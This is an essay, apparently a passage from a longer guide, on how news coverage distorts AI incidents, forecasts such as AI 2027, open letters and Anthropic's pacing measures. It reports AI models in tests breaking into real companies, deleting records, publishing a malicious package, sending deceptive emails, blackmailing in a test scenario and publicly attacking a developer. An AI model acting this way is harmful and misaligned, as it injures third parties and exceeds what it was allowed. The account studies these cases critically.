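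The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases all happened in tests run by the same outside company, Irregular. Anthropic's were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a computer and find hidden information, the "flag". According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave it access.

Anthropic published a longer account in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case. In the four cases:

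- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped when it realized that the system was real.
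- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

"It was only a test" is therefore a poor description. The exercise was fictional, but the companies and their data were not.

"Breakout" fits OpenAI's models, which defeated the barrier around them, but not Anthropic's account of Claude. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had gone online through a path that was already open and had made no deliberate attempt to escape. A day later, Fortune contradicted that account in its headline, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). The following week, Fortune (2026) described Claude as "exploiting weaknesses in their testing environments", which is closer to what OpenAI's models had done. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that Meta's model had accessed the internet "on its own". That is true in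 the sense that nobody told it to, but two paragraphs later Meta explains that a misconfiguration let it through.

Suppose an AI model is tested on breaking into a simulated computer system, but someone has left the test environment connected to the internet, and the model breaks into a real company's system. The model hasn't escaped, since the connection was already open. The company has still been broken into, though, and it will want to know how many signs that its system was real the model missed before it identified the system as real.

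### How Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic later changed its answer to that last question. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because Claude had believed "arguably reasonably" that the systems were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgment and said that the models showed "biased reasoning", meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and "recklessness", meaning that they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

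The change came from experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its attack and edited what it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of the same evidence without the history of the attack, and those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

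In July, Anthropic saw the research model's decision to stop as a possible sign that more advanced models respond better. By September, researchers had rerun the same situation and the model had continued its attack most of the time, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

Anthropic has since abandoned the explanation it gave in August, so even a news story that quoted it accurately is now out of date. This can happen to any faithful report of a preliminary source. The September account isn't final either. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate with access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. An outside investigation matters because both accounts come from the company whose models did the damage.

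### What the news reports kept

Gold's (2026) CNN report, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, opens by adding Meta to the list of companies "with AI agents going rogue". It then quotes Meta blaming a misconfiguration and Irregular denying any "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". (A sandbox is an isolated environment for running software safely.) Readers don't learn that the test consisted of telling a model to hack something.

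Compared with Anthropic's September assessment, each half of the CNN report is incomplete. "Going rogue" suggests that a model dropped its assignment to pursue something else. Anthropic found that its models pursued only the exercise they had been given, never coordinated with other agents and never tried to hide what they had done. Some of them tried to stop. "Misconfiguration" explains how a model got online but not why it continued as the evidence accumulated. Gold was writing about Meta in August, so she couldn't have known what Anthropic would publish about its own models a month later. It is unknown whether Meta's model reasoned the same way.

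Irregular's phrase about sophistication doesn't indicate how serious the incident was, since even an unsophisticated method, such as guessing a weak password, can expose a company's data. According to Gold, The Information had reported that Meta's model made changes inside the other company's system.

According to CNN, Irregular said that there was no sandbox escape. A later Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), attributed the remark to Meta. Both companies had reasons to play the incident down, but only Irregular had set up the test.

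The Indian Express ran its report on Google under the same headline as The Straits Times, using wording from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. "First known breakout by Google's AI" overstates what Gemini did, just as saying Claude broke out of a cage overstates what Claude did, because Irregular attributed the Google case to the same issue that had affected the other labs. But the headline does limit "first" to Google. Senjo M R's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) and The News International's *Google’s Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known AI breakout* (2026) dropped that limit, which made the claim false. OpenAI had disclosed its models' escape two months earlier, and Senjo M R's own article mentions similar breaches at three other companies.

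Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, got the order of events right with the word "also", and the summary line attributed the incident to a misconfiguration. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, never describes the incident as an escape. The line beneath that headline, "The details point to human error on this one", is fair about how Gemini got online, but it leaves open whether a better model would have checked whose systems it was entering.

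Google's statement was the mildest. A vice president, Heather Adkins, said that Gemini had accessed three real companies' websites after misidentifying them as within the scope of its test, and had stopped each time it detected the mistake. Google had known since late July but did not disclose the hacks until the Wall Street Journal asked. According to Senjo M R, Google's reasons were that the model had done no damage and that the process resembled a bug bounty. That comparison is generous, because in a bug bounty a company invites outsiders to look for flaws. Gemini stopped all three times, which is better than Anthropic's models did, but Anthropic's experience with its research model is a reason not to conclude too much from three cases.

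The OECD's monitor of AI incidents carried two AI-generated entries on the Meta case, both dated August 6, that differed on whether there had been any harm. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classified the case as harm to property, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) stated that "no damage occurred".

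Not all of these incidents resulted from misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in its own cybersecurity tests in late July, which mostly involved Mythos 5. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a log of such incidents, quotes the institute's finding of 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts. These included sending deceptive emails to real people and inventing a second user to vouch for the first. The institute knew of no resulting harm. Anthropic's statement that Claude never concealed its actions applies only to the four cases in its own assessment, so a reporter would be wrong to apply it to Claude's behavior in general.

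### Did an AI agent bully a software developer?

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a Denver engineer who helps maintain an open-source project, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. The Wall Street Journal reported that an AI had "bullied" Shambaugh, who called the agent "a baby version" of something that worried him for the future.

The Internet Governance Project, a policy research group at Georgia Tech, objected that nobody had shown that the agent was acting autonomously. It asked which model this was, whether the project was real or a simulation, who had set up the agent's accounts, and whether a human had told the agent to react angrily to rejection. These are good questions for any such story, but the group didn't answer them. In several, it also assumed that the episode was a laboratory experiment, as when it asked whether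 "the humans in the lab" had involved Shambaugh without his knowledge.

Shambaugh's own posts describe a real submission to Matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts, from an agent whose owner he did not know. Somebody later contacted him anonymously, claimed to have run the agent, and denied telling it to write the blog post attacking him. Outsiders can't verify that account, and the blog post would look the same whether the agent, once set loose, chose both the target and the insults or somebody used it to smear a volunteer.

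The Internet Governance Project also claims more broadly that evidence of autonomy disappears once experimenters disclose exactly what they told the system. The claim fits the blackmail test fairly well, because the disclosed setup explains much of the result. It fits the intrusions less well, because Anthropic disclosed its instructions and they don't explain why Mythos 5 continued despite so many signs that the internet was real.

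Part of the disagreement is about what "autonomy" means. In the intrusions, humans set the goal of finding the flag, and the model chose the means, which included attacking strangers. People can agree on those facts and still disagree about whether the model was autonomous, because some reserve the word for machines with goals of their own and others use it for machines that act without step-by-step direction. "Bullied" also implies that the agent meant to hurt or intimidate Shambaugh. A reporter could avoid both disputes by writing that an agent published a personal attack on him and that nobody has established how far a human directed it.

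### Can, tends to, did

A capability is something a system can do under some conditions. A tendency is how often the system does it under stated conditions. An incident is an occasion when the system did it and affected something outside the test. Small changes to the verb distinguish the three: an AI *can blackmail* people, *blackmails* people, or *blackmailed* someone. The Claude Opus 4 test supports the claim about capability and, for one scenario, a version of the claim about tendency. Headlines often suggested an incident.

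A figure for how often a model behaves harmfully means little without the conditions under which it was measured. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had reached real organizations' systems, or about one in 23,500. When researchers later rebuilt the Mythos 5 situation as a simulation, Anthropic found that the model committed a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Both figures can be right, because the first includes every run in which a model might have got online, most of which gave it no occasion to attack anyone real, while the second covers only a situation in which things had already gone wrong.

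The number of incidents depends on how often tests accidentally expose real systems and how often models attack those systems. Suppose one test in 10,000 is faulty in this way, and a model attacks in 80% of those cases. Ten million tests would produce 1,000 faulty setups and 800 attacks. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did harm in about 30% of simulated runs, and at that rate there would be 300 attacks. Better test environments could help even more. If only one test in a million were faulty, the 80% model would carry out eight attacks.

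Those rates are uncertain. The newer models took harmful actions only after their output described their surroundings as simulated, which was correct in this case. Anthropic is cautious about how well the results predict behavior on the real internet.

| Case | What the system could do | How often | Effect outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force drone | Nothing shown, since nobody ran the test | No data | None |
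| GPT-4's CAPTCHA | Invent an excuse to deceive someone | One example | A real worker was misled |
| Claude Opus 4's blackmail | Use a secret as a threat | 84% of runs in one scenario | None |
| Claude Mythos 5's intrusion | Break into a real company | About 80% in a later simulation | 15 systems ran the package |
| Gemini's intrusions | Guess or find passwords | Three known cases, no rate | Three companies' systems |
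| The agent and Shambaugh | Write and publish a personal attack | One case | A public attack on a real person |

An AI incident can be minor. By October 10, Willison had labeled 20 posts "accidental-cyberattacks". The latest quoted a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. The applications were incomplete, and the department didn't process them. A headline could accurately call this an AI incident involving the US government, but many readers would imagine something much worse.

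## How forecasts, open letters and proposals are restated

Forecasters sometimes describe one possible future in detail to see whether it is coherent. Campaigners may ask for a ban that would end once certain conditions were met. When a retelling leaves out "one possible" or the conditions, readers mistake the scenario for a prediction or the proposal for a demand for an unconditional ban.

### A scenario named after a year

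In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. It is a detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research during 2027. By around the end of the year, OpenBrain has superintelligence.

The story splits into two endings when researchers find evidence that OpenBrain's best model is working against them. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using the model because a Chinese competitor is only months behind, and in 2030 the AI kills humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops relying on the model, brings in outside experts and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence still arrives and humanity survives, but a small committee ends up with enormous power.

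The year in the title is when AI overtakes people in the scenario, and extinction comes three years later in one of its two endings. The authors said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, so dismissing the scenario as fiction would be wrong. But a detailed story can be its authors' best guess and still be very unlikely to come true as written.

In November 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a note to "AI 2027" saying that 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year" for artificial general intelligence (AGI) when they published, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Kokotajlo's own median at publication was 2028.

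### The most likely year and the median

Suppose a forecaster gives these chances that AI will overtake people at AI research. The numbers are invented.

| Year | Chance that it happens then | Chance that it has happened by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 11% | 35% |
| 2029 | 8% | 43% |
| 2030 | 6% | 49% |
| 2031 | 5% | 54% |
| 2032 to 2040 | 22% | 76% |
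| Later or never | 24% | 100% |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027. The median is 2031, the year the cumulative probability passes 50%. The median is later because the distribution is skewed. AI can't arrive earlier than today, but it could take decades, and the small probabilities of those later years add up.

This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while believing there is an 84% chance that it is the wrong one, so "She expects it in 2027" would be a bad summary.

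The median also moves as time passes. If the event doesn't happen in 2026 or 2027, 76 of the original 100 percentage points remain, and half of those is 38. Adding the 24 already used up gives 62, which the forecast reaches in 2035 if the chances for 2032 to 2040 are spread evenly. In two years the median has become four years later, though the forecaster has learned only that the event hasn't happened yet. A headline writer could say that she had "delayed" her prediction.

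### Moving the date of the end of humanity

Kokotajlo and his colleagues did change their minds. In November 2025 he wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his usual answer was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". In December 2025 the group published a new forecasting model with later dates.

The Guardian reported this in January 2026 under the headline *Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The word "possible" is a useful qualifier, but the dates that had moved were for automated coding and superintelligence. The article said the new forecast didn't estimate when AI might destroy humanity. It also said that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had expected it to take longer.

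The business magazine Inc. reported in a headline that an expert had "predicted AI would end humanity in 2027" and was changing his timeline. The headline combines the scenario's title with the worse of its endings, and misstates the event, the date and the likelihood. The Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". The AI Futures Project replied that the coverage contained substantial errors and that its members had never been confident that AGI would arrive by 2027.

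The comparison of old and new dates also mixed two kinds of estimate. The 2027 date was a most likely year, while Kokotajlo's "around 2030" is closer to a median. His median moved by about two years, rather than the three years between those dates.

The authors caused some of this confusion by choosing the title and by publishing the explanatory note more than seven months after the scenario. A reporter who wrote that they had pushed back their dates was correct on that point.

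### A mild letter and its headlines

An open letter usually has a short text that thousands of people have signed. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published one called *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The letter followed a private conference of about 70 researchers in Puerto Rico. Its signatories wanted research into "maximizing the societal benefit of AI", and it mentioned "potential pitfalls".

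Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticized news outlets for turning the letter into a call to protect humanity from machines and rein in research. It singled out headlines from CNET and the BBC, and noted that neither story quoted anyone who had helped write the letter. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to it, told the magazine that it was partly meant to calm such fears. AI taking over was "one angle that you could worry about", he said, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had focused almost entirely on superintelligence.

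The criticism went too far in the other direction. The Popular Science writer had treated Selman's "us" as if it included everyone behind the letter. But the research document that accompanied the letter had a section on superintelligence, so reporters hadn't invented the subject. Shortly after the article appeared, Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research that the institute would oversee, and talked about outcomes from which civilization might not recover. The magazine then added an update in which the writer admitted he had "underplayed" the institute's interest in immediate action on superintelligence.

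### Six months, above GPT-4

In March 2023, the institute published a much more drastic letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The letter also said that this "does not mean a pause on AI development in general".

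When the letter came out, GPT-4 was two weeks old and among the most capable models, so almost every AI project fell below the letter's threshold and could have continued. The letter didn't explain how to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4, which would have made the threshold hard to enforce.

Headlines left out both the threshold and the length. The BBC's headline was "Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training", Reuters wrote that Musk and others "urge AI pause", and the Guardian described a letter "demanding AI research pause". "AI research pause" is the worst of these, because the signatories wanted the labs to spend the six months on safety research. Reuters included the threshold and the six months in its opening sentence but omitted "at least", which turned a minimum into a fixed term.

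Years later, short references to the letter still leave out its terms. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dismissed the 2023 idea of "pausing or slowing AI", arguing that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. That objection applies to the letter's actual proposal as well as to the broader idea, so the loose wording does little to weaken his argument. An Associated Press article, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), made the letter sound milder by linking to it as an example of watchdogs urging the industry "to slow its development".

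The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has called the letter a mistake, and in *On The Adolescence of Technology* he gives it as an example of "overreach" by people worried about AI. Anyone who knows the letter only from headlines will think he is objecting to a demand to stop all AI research.

The letter also misreported one of its own sources. Its first sentence refers to the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence", "as shown by extensive research", and the first paper it cites is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. That paper warns about biased text, environmental costs and people mistaking fluent output for understanding. Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote it, objected that the harms it describes were never about AI being too powerful.

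### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

The Guardian's headline was *Harry and Meghan join AI pioneers in call for ban on superintelligent systems*. Time's was *Open Letter Calls for Ban on Superintelligent AI Development*. The Associated Press also used "ban" and led with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. All three kept the most important limit, that the prohibition would cover superintelligence and not AI in general, but were too short to include the conditions.

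The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and saw it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. But a prohibition is a ban for as long as it lasts, and this one would be permanent if its conditions proved impossible to meet. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would count as strong. "Call for ban" is a fair headline if the article also describes what would end the ban. A writer who claims that the signatories want superintelligence banned forever goes beyond the text, since some of them may hope to see it built.

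### An airstrike on a rogue data center

A week after the date on the 2023 pause letter, Time published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thought the letter's proposal did not go far enough. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, a falling limit on the computing power anyone could use for training, and international agreements to stop the work from moving elsewhere.

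He then wrote that if intelligence showed that "a country outside the agreement" was building a large cluster of AI chips, governments should fear a war less than a violation of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear powers should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

Futurism's headline was *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers to Stop Rise of AI*. Some people on social media wrote that he wanted nuclear strikes. Business Insider's headline quoted "shut it all down" and the worldwide ban but left out the use of force, which is the part readers would most want to dispute.

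| Point | Yudkowsky's essay | "Calls for bombing data centers" |
|---|---|---|
| Who would act | Governments | Not stated |
| Target | A "rogue" data center | Data centers |
| Conditions | After an international agreement, if a country builds a forbidden cluster | None |
| Means | An airstrike | Bombing |

Yudkowsky replied that if he had meant a nuclear first strike against a country for refusing to sign, he would have said so plainly. In an addendum dated the day after publication, he cited George Orwell and Robert Heinlein on the duty to admit that politics rests on force. He said he had mentioned the airstrike because a writer who proposes a law should not hide what enforcing it may require.

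The critics were right about a good deal. Yudkowsky himself wrote "airstrike", which means bombing. In the passage about nuclear risk, he accepts a greater chance of nuclear war in order to enforce the treaty, though he doesn't call for nuclear strikes. A reader may reasonably find that the most alarming sentence in the essay. His defenders sometimes describe the proposal as ordinary treaty enforcement, which is too mild, because bombing a country "outside the agreement" would impose the treaty's terms on a state that never accepted them.

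"Calls for bombing data centers" is misleading on its own. Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes to enforce a treaty that nobody had agreed to, so there were no rogue data centers to bomb. Someone who read only the headline could think he wanted to attack the data centers that existed in 2023. "Calls for a global ban on large AI training runs, enforced by airstrikes if necessary" takes a few more words and would still have alarmed many people.

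### From "pause" to "pacing"

By 2026 some people inside the AI companies were asking for a slowdown, and many of them avoided the word "pause" in favor of "pacing". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified level of capability are developed. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) explains that a pause halts progress and later resumes it, while pacing means choosing a speed and adjusting it. He also complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, so "opponents will accuse proponents of things they don't want" and supporters will promise benefits that never come.

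In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei, signed a letter asking the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that countries would need to control the speed of automated AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) attributes the request to the whole industry, which is a stretch even though a chief executive and several chief scientists signed. It also presents a request for the means to slow down as a request to be slowed down.

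A month earlier, Anthropic had discussed a possible pause in a report on recursive self-improvement. Fudan University's summary kept the conditions. Laboratories in several countries would have to suspend work together and let others verify that they had, because one that stopped alone would fall behind and accomplish much less. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* leaves these conditions out of its headline, which reads as a plain instruction. The article treated the report's forecasts more carefully, telling readers that unknown bottlenecks might slow progress.

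### What Amodei proposed in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. He wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," but added a few paragraphs later that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, Anthropic would still train models, but companies would take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it.

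Amodei's plan had three steps, and he committed Anthropic to taking only the first on its own, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The second step, limiting the rate of progress, required companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with help from governments. The third required agreement with authoritarian states. It would have been accurate to report that "Amodei calls for a slowdown", but wrong to report that Anthropic had promised in September to slow down by itself.

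Fortune (2026) had already applied the word "pause" to the company's plans ten days before the essay was published. The web address of its story contains the words "anthropic ai pause". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted in the story, called the measures "temporary pace changes".

### Four things Anthropic held back

On November 30, Amodei announced in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic had acted on its own. He also repeated his view that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". Reporters had to distinguish between several measures.

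| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve alignment and protect the model from theft |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve | The filters fell short of the company's standard |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | No length given | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring |
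| Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment | To slow recursive self-improvement |

Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay in pretraining, and that it could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January. Existing models stayed on sale during the delay, as Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and research continued.

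Several reports got the main point right. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining "until at least January", which makes clear that January was the earliest date. Ortutay reported the training delay in the first sentence and quoted Amodei's rejection of a pause, so readers who reached the quote could see that he had not changed his mind. Ortutay's one slip was calling the model Anthropic's "latest" when its training had not begun.

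"Pause" was also correct when it referred to releases, because Amodei had used the word that way himself. Eadicicco (2026) reported the release pause accurately for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Some writers merged Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining a model that didn't exist yet with its pause in releases, which had no fixed length. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, began by writing that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model, and then that researchers would have "six more weeks" to develop protections for it. Further down, Johnson quoted Amodei's sentences about releases correctly. Nolan (2026) also merged the two in the title that search engines show, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The headline on the page itself omits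 "the release of", and Nolan wrote in the second sentence that Anthropic had pushed back training.

Other headlines shortened "pretraining of the next model" to "the next model". Gangwar (2026) did this in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The headline is probably true in a sense, since a model that starts training later is likely to come out later, but Anthropic had not announced a release date. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) is more misleading because it could lead customers to expect to use the model in January, when Anthropic planned only to begin training it.

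Such a mistake can affect someone's plans. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), a digest based on a single Bloomberg report, reported that Anthropic had "put off releasing" the model and advised software teams to plan for a later release.

### Who wants a halt?

AIAIAI.FYI also wrote in its headline that Amodei "urges US power to pause AI". He had proposed that the government should be able to block particular releases, training runs and internal deployments that present an unacceptable risk, under a well-defined administrative process. Such a block would pause the company concerned, but "pause AI" describes something he had called infeasible and undesirable in the same essay. Johnson went further and wrote that Anthropic's own pause was meant to nudge competitors to call for "a larger halt". But Amodei hoped that competitors would follow his example by slowing down.

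People who want a halt have distinguished it from Amodei's proposal. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. He listed Amodei's rejection of a pause as one of two major disagreements.

Lifland also estimated that, in his group's model, starting one pretraining run six weeks late while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. Amodei had called six weeks "very substantial" in comparison with the few months that usually separate leading American companies, so both descriptions can be right. But "Anthropic delays dangerous AI by six weeks" would be a bad summary of either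 man's view.

Even readers who had the original passage in front of them changed its terms. On the forum LessWrong, StanislavKrym (2026) copied out the paragraph about "at least six weeks" under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, which drops "at least". "Paused" also suggests that pretraining had already started, which it hadn't. A commenter asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished training other models and been about to use its computers for something else anyway. The essay doesn't include enough information to answer this, but a reporter can leave the question open by writing that Anthropic "says it has delayed" pretraining.

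In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) changed what Amodei had conceded, writing, "As Dario admits, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence" in order to set an example on safety. Amodei had written that his strategy "does not mean rushing to build safe AI" before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. He did admit that the strategy works better for a company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A critic can argue that this amounts to racing, and may well be right, but that is the critic's conclusion, and Amodei had denied it in a passage Mowshowitz quoted just before making the claim.

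## Claims about why people warn of extinction

Mowshowitz was at least describing a strategy that Amodei had set out in public. Other commentators claim that people who warn of extinction have secret motives, such as attracting investment or weakening laws. A motive is harder to check than a quotation, and reports that allege one often leave out the speaker's stated reasons for thinking AI is dangerous.

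People commonly make four claims about why others warn of extinction: that the AI industry invented the extinction story, that the warnings are marketing, that they help companies escape regulation, and that somebody buys or coordinates the coverage. Each claim has some evidence, but people usually state it more strongly than the evidence supports.

### Did the industry invent the story?

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 article in the British magazine Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry took advantage of a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. He also mentions earlier warnings by the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The line beneath the headline describes AI extinction as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself", which a reader could easily take to mean that the industry invented it,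 a stronger claim than Ball makes in the article.

The idea is older than the companies. In a 1951 talk, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip us, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He credited the thought to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described a machine that could design better machines, which is the core of recursive self-improvement. He called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

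Turing spoke of control, and Good opened his paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. Neither was predicting extinction, though in 1998 Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". The full argument came later, also from outside the industry. Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the possible causes of human extinction in a 2002 paper, eight years before DeepMind was founded. He developed the argument at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a year before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic was.

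"The industry spread it" is a much better claim. Bostrom's book was a bestseller, but no philosopher's warning has reached as many people as Coxon's. Coxon had an audience because he had worked at the labs. Ball complains that interviewers assume the people who build the technology must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." instead of asking how anyone arrives at such a number.

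Even so, the companies had to pick up the idea before they could spread it. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where people discussed AI catastrophe long before ChatGPT. Habryka wrote in 2024 that the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies had been "heavily influenced by ideas from LessWrong". His examples include Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind and an early poster on the forum. Habryka was claiming credit for his own community, so he may have exaggerated. But the Freethink article, which is hostile to that community, also says that LessWrong influenced the companies' leaders.

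"The industry" is also too broad. Meta's leaders didn't sign the 2023 extinction statement, and some AI investors are spending heavily to oppose people who give such warnings. It would be more accurate to say that the founders of several leading AI companies took up an older idea and gave it a far larger audience. This correction doesn't weaken Ball's complaint about credulous interviewers.

### Are the warnings marketing?

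"Criti-hype" is criticism that advertises a technology's power. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word in 2021, mostly to describe academics and journalists who believed companies' inflated claims about their products and then wrote about the products as a menace. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, instead defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Jones's accusation is more serious than Vinsel's because it is about executives misleading people on purpose, rather than critics making a mistake.

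Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, calls apocalyptic statements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype". The accusation has some logic. A product that might end humanity must be very powerful, and investors are paying for that power. They can also ignore the chance of extinction when valuing a share, since no investment pays off if everyone is dead. Anthropic has an obvious interest in attracting investors. It filed confidentially to sell shares to the public in June 2026, the same month it published its report discussing a possible pause.

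Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction has increased investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the money and made people worry. Lennard (2026) acknowledged in an otherwise scathing article, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, that AI stocks fell when several chief executives called for a slowdown in September 2026. Stocks fall for many reasons, and a marketing campaign can fail, so none of this shows what the executives intended, but it does mean that nobody should report the commercial benefit as a fact.

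The marketing theory does not explain the employees' warnings well. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. The Axios headline says he "gave up his equity", but this is true only of his Anthropic equity. He still has a stake in OpenAI, though accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise the value of that stake.

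Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence is also poor advertising. According to Swoboda and colleagues, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to the authorities. If companies wanted their staff to talk about danger, OpenAI would have had no reason to do what the whistleblowers alleged.

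Executives are a harder case, since they stay in their jobs and keep their shares.

### Telling sincerity from strategy

An action helps distinguish sincere people from pretenders only if one group is more likely to take it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 in 100 sincere employees would resign before their shares vested, but only 2 in 100 pretenders would. Someone who initially thought an employee was equally likely to be either should, after such a resignation, put the odds of sincerity at ten to one, or about 91%. If 60 in 100 of each group would sign an open letter, a signature should leave the odds even.

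Making a sacrifice for a belief is better evidence of sincerity than a strongly worded statement. Private messages that match the public warnings would also be good evidence, as would a record of the same warning from before the person had anything to sell. In February 2015, ten months before the launch of OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". ChatGPT didn't exist yet, so he can't have made this up to sell it. But he then helped found OpenAI, which promised to build such machines safely, so the belief was useful to him early on.

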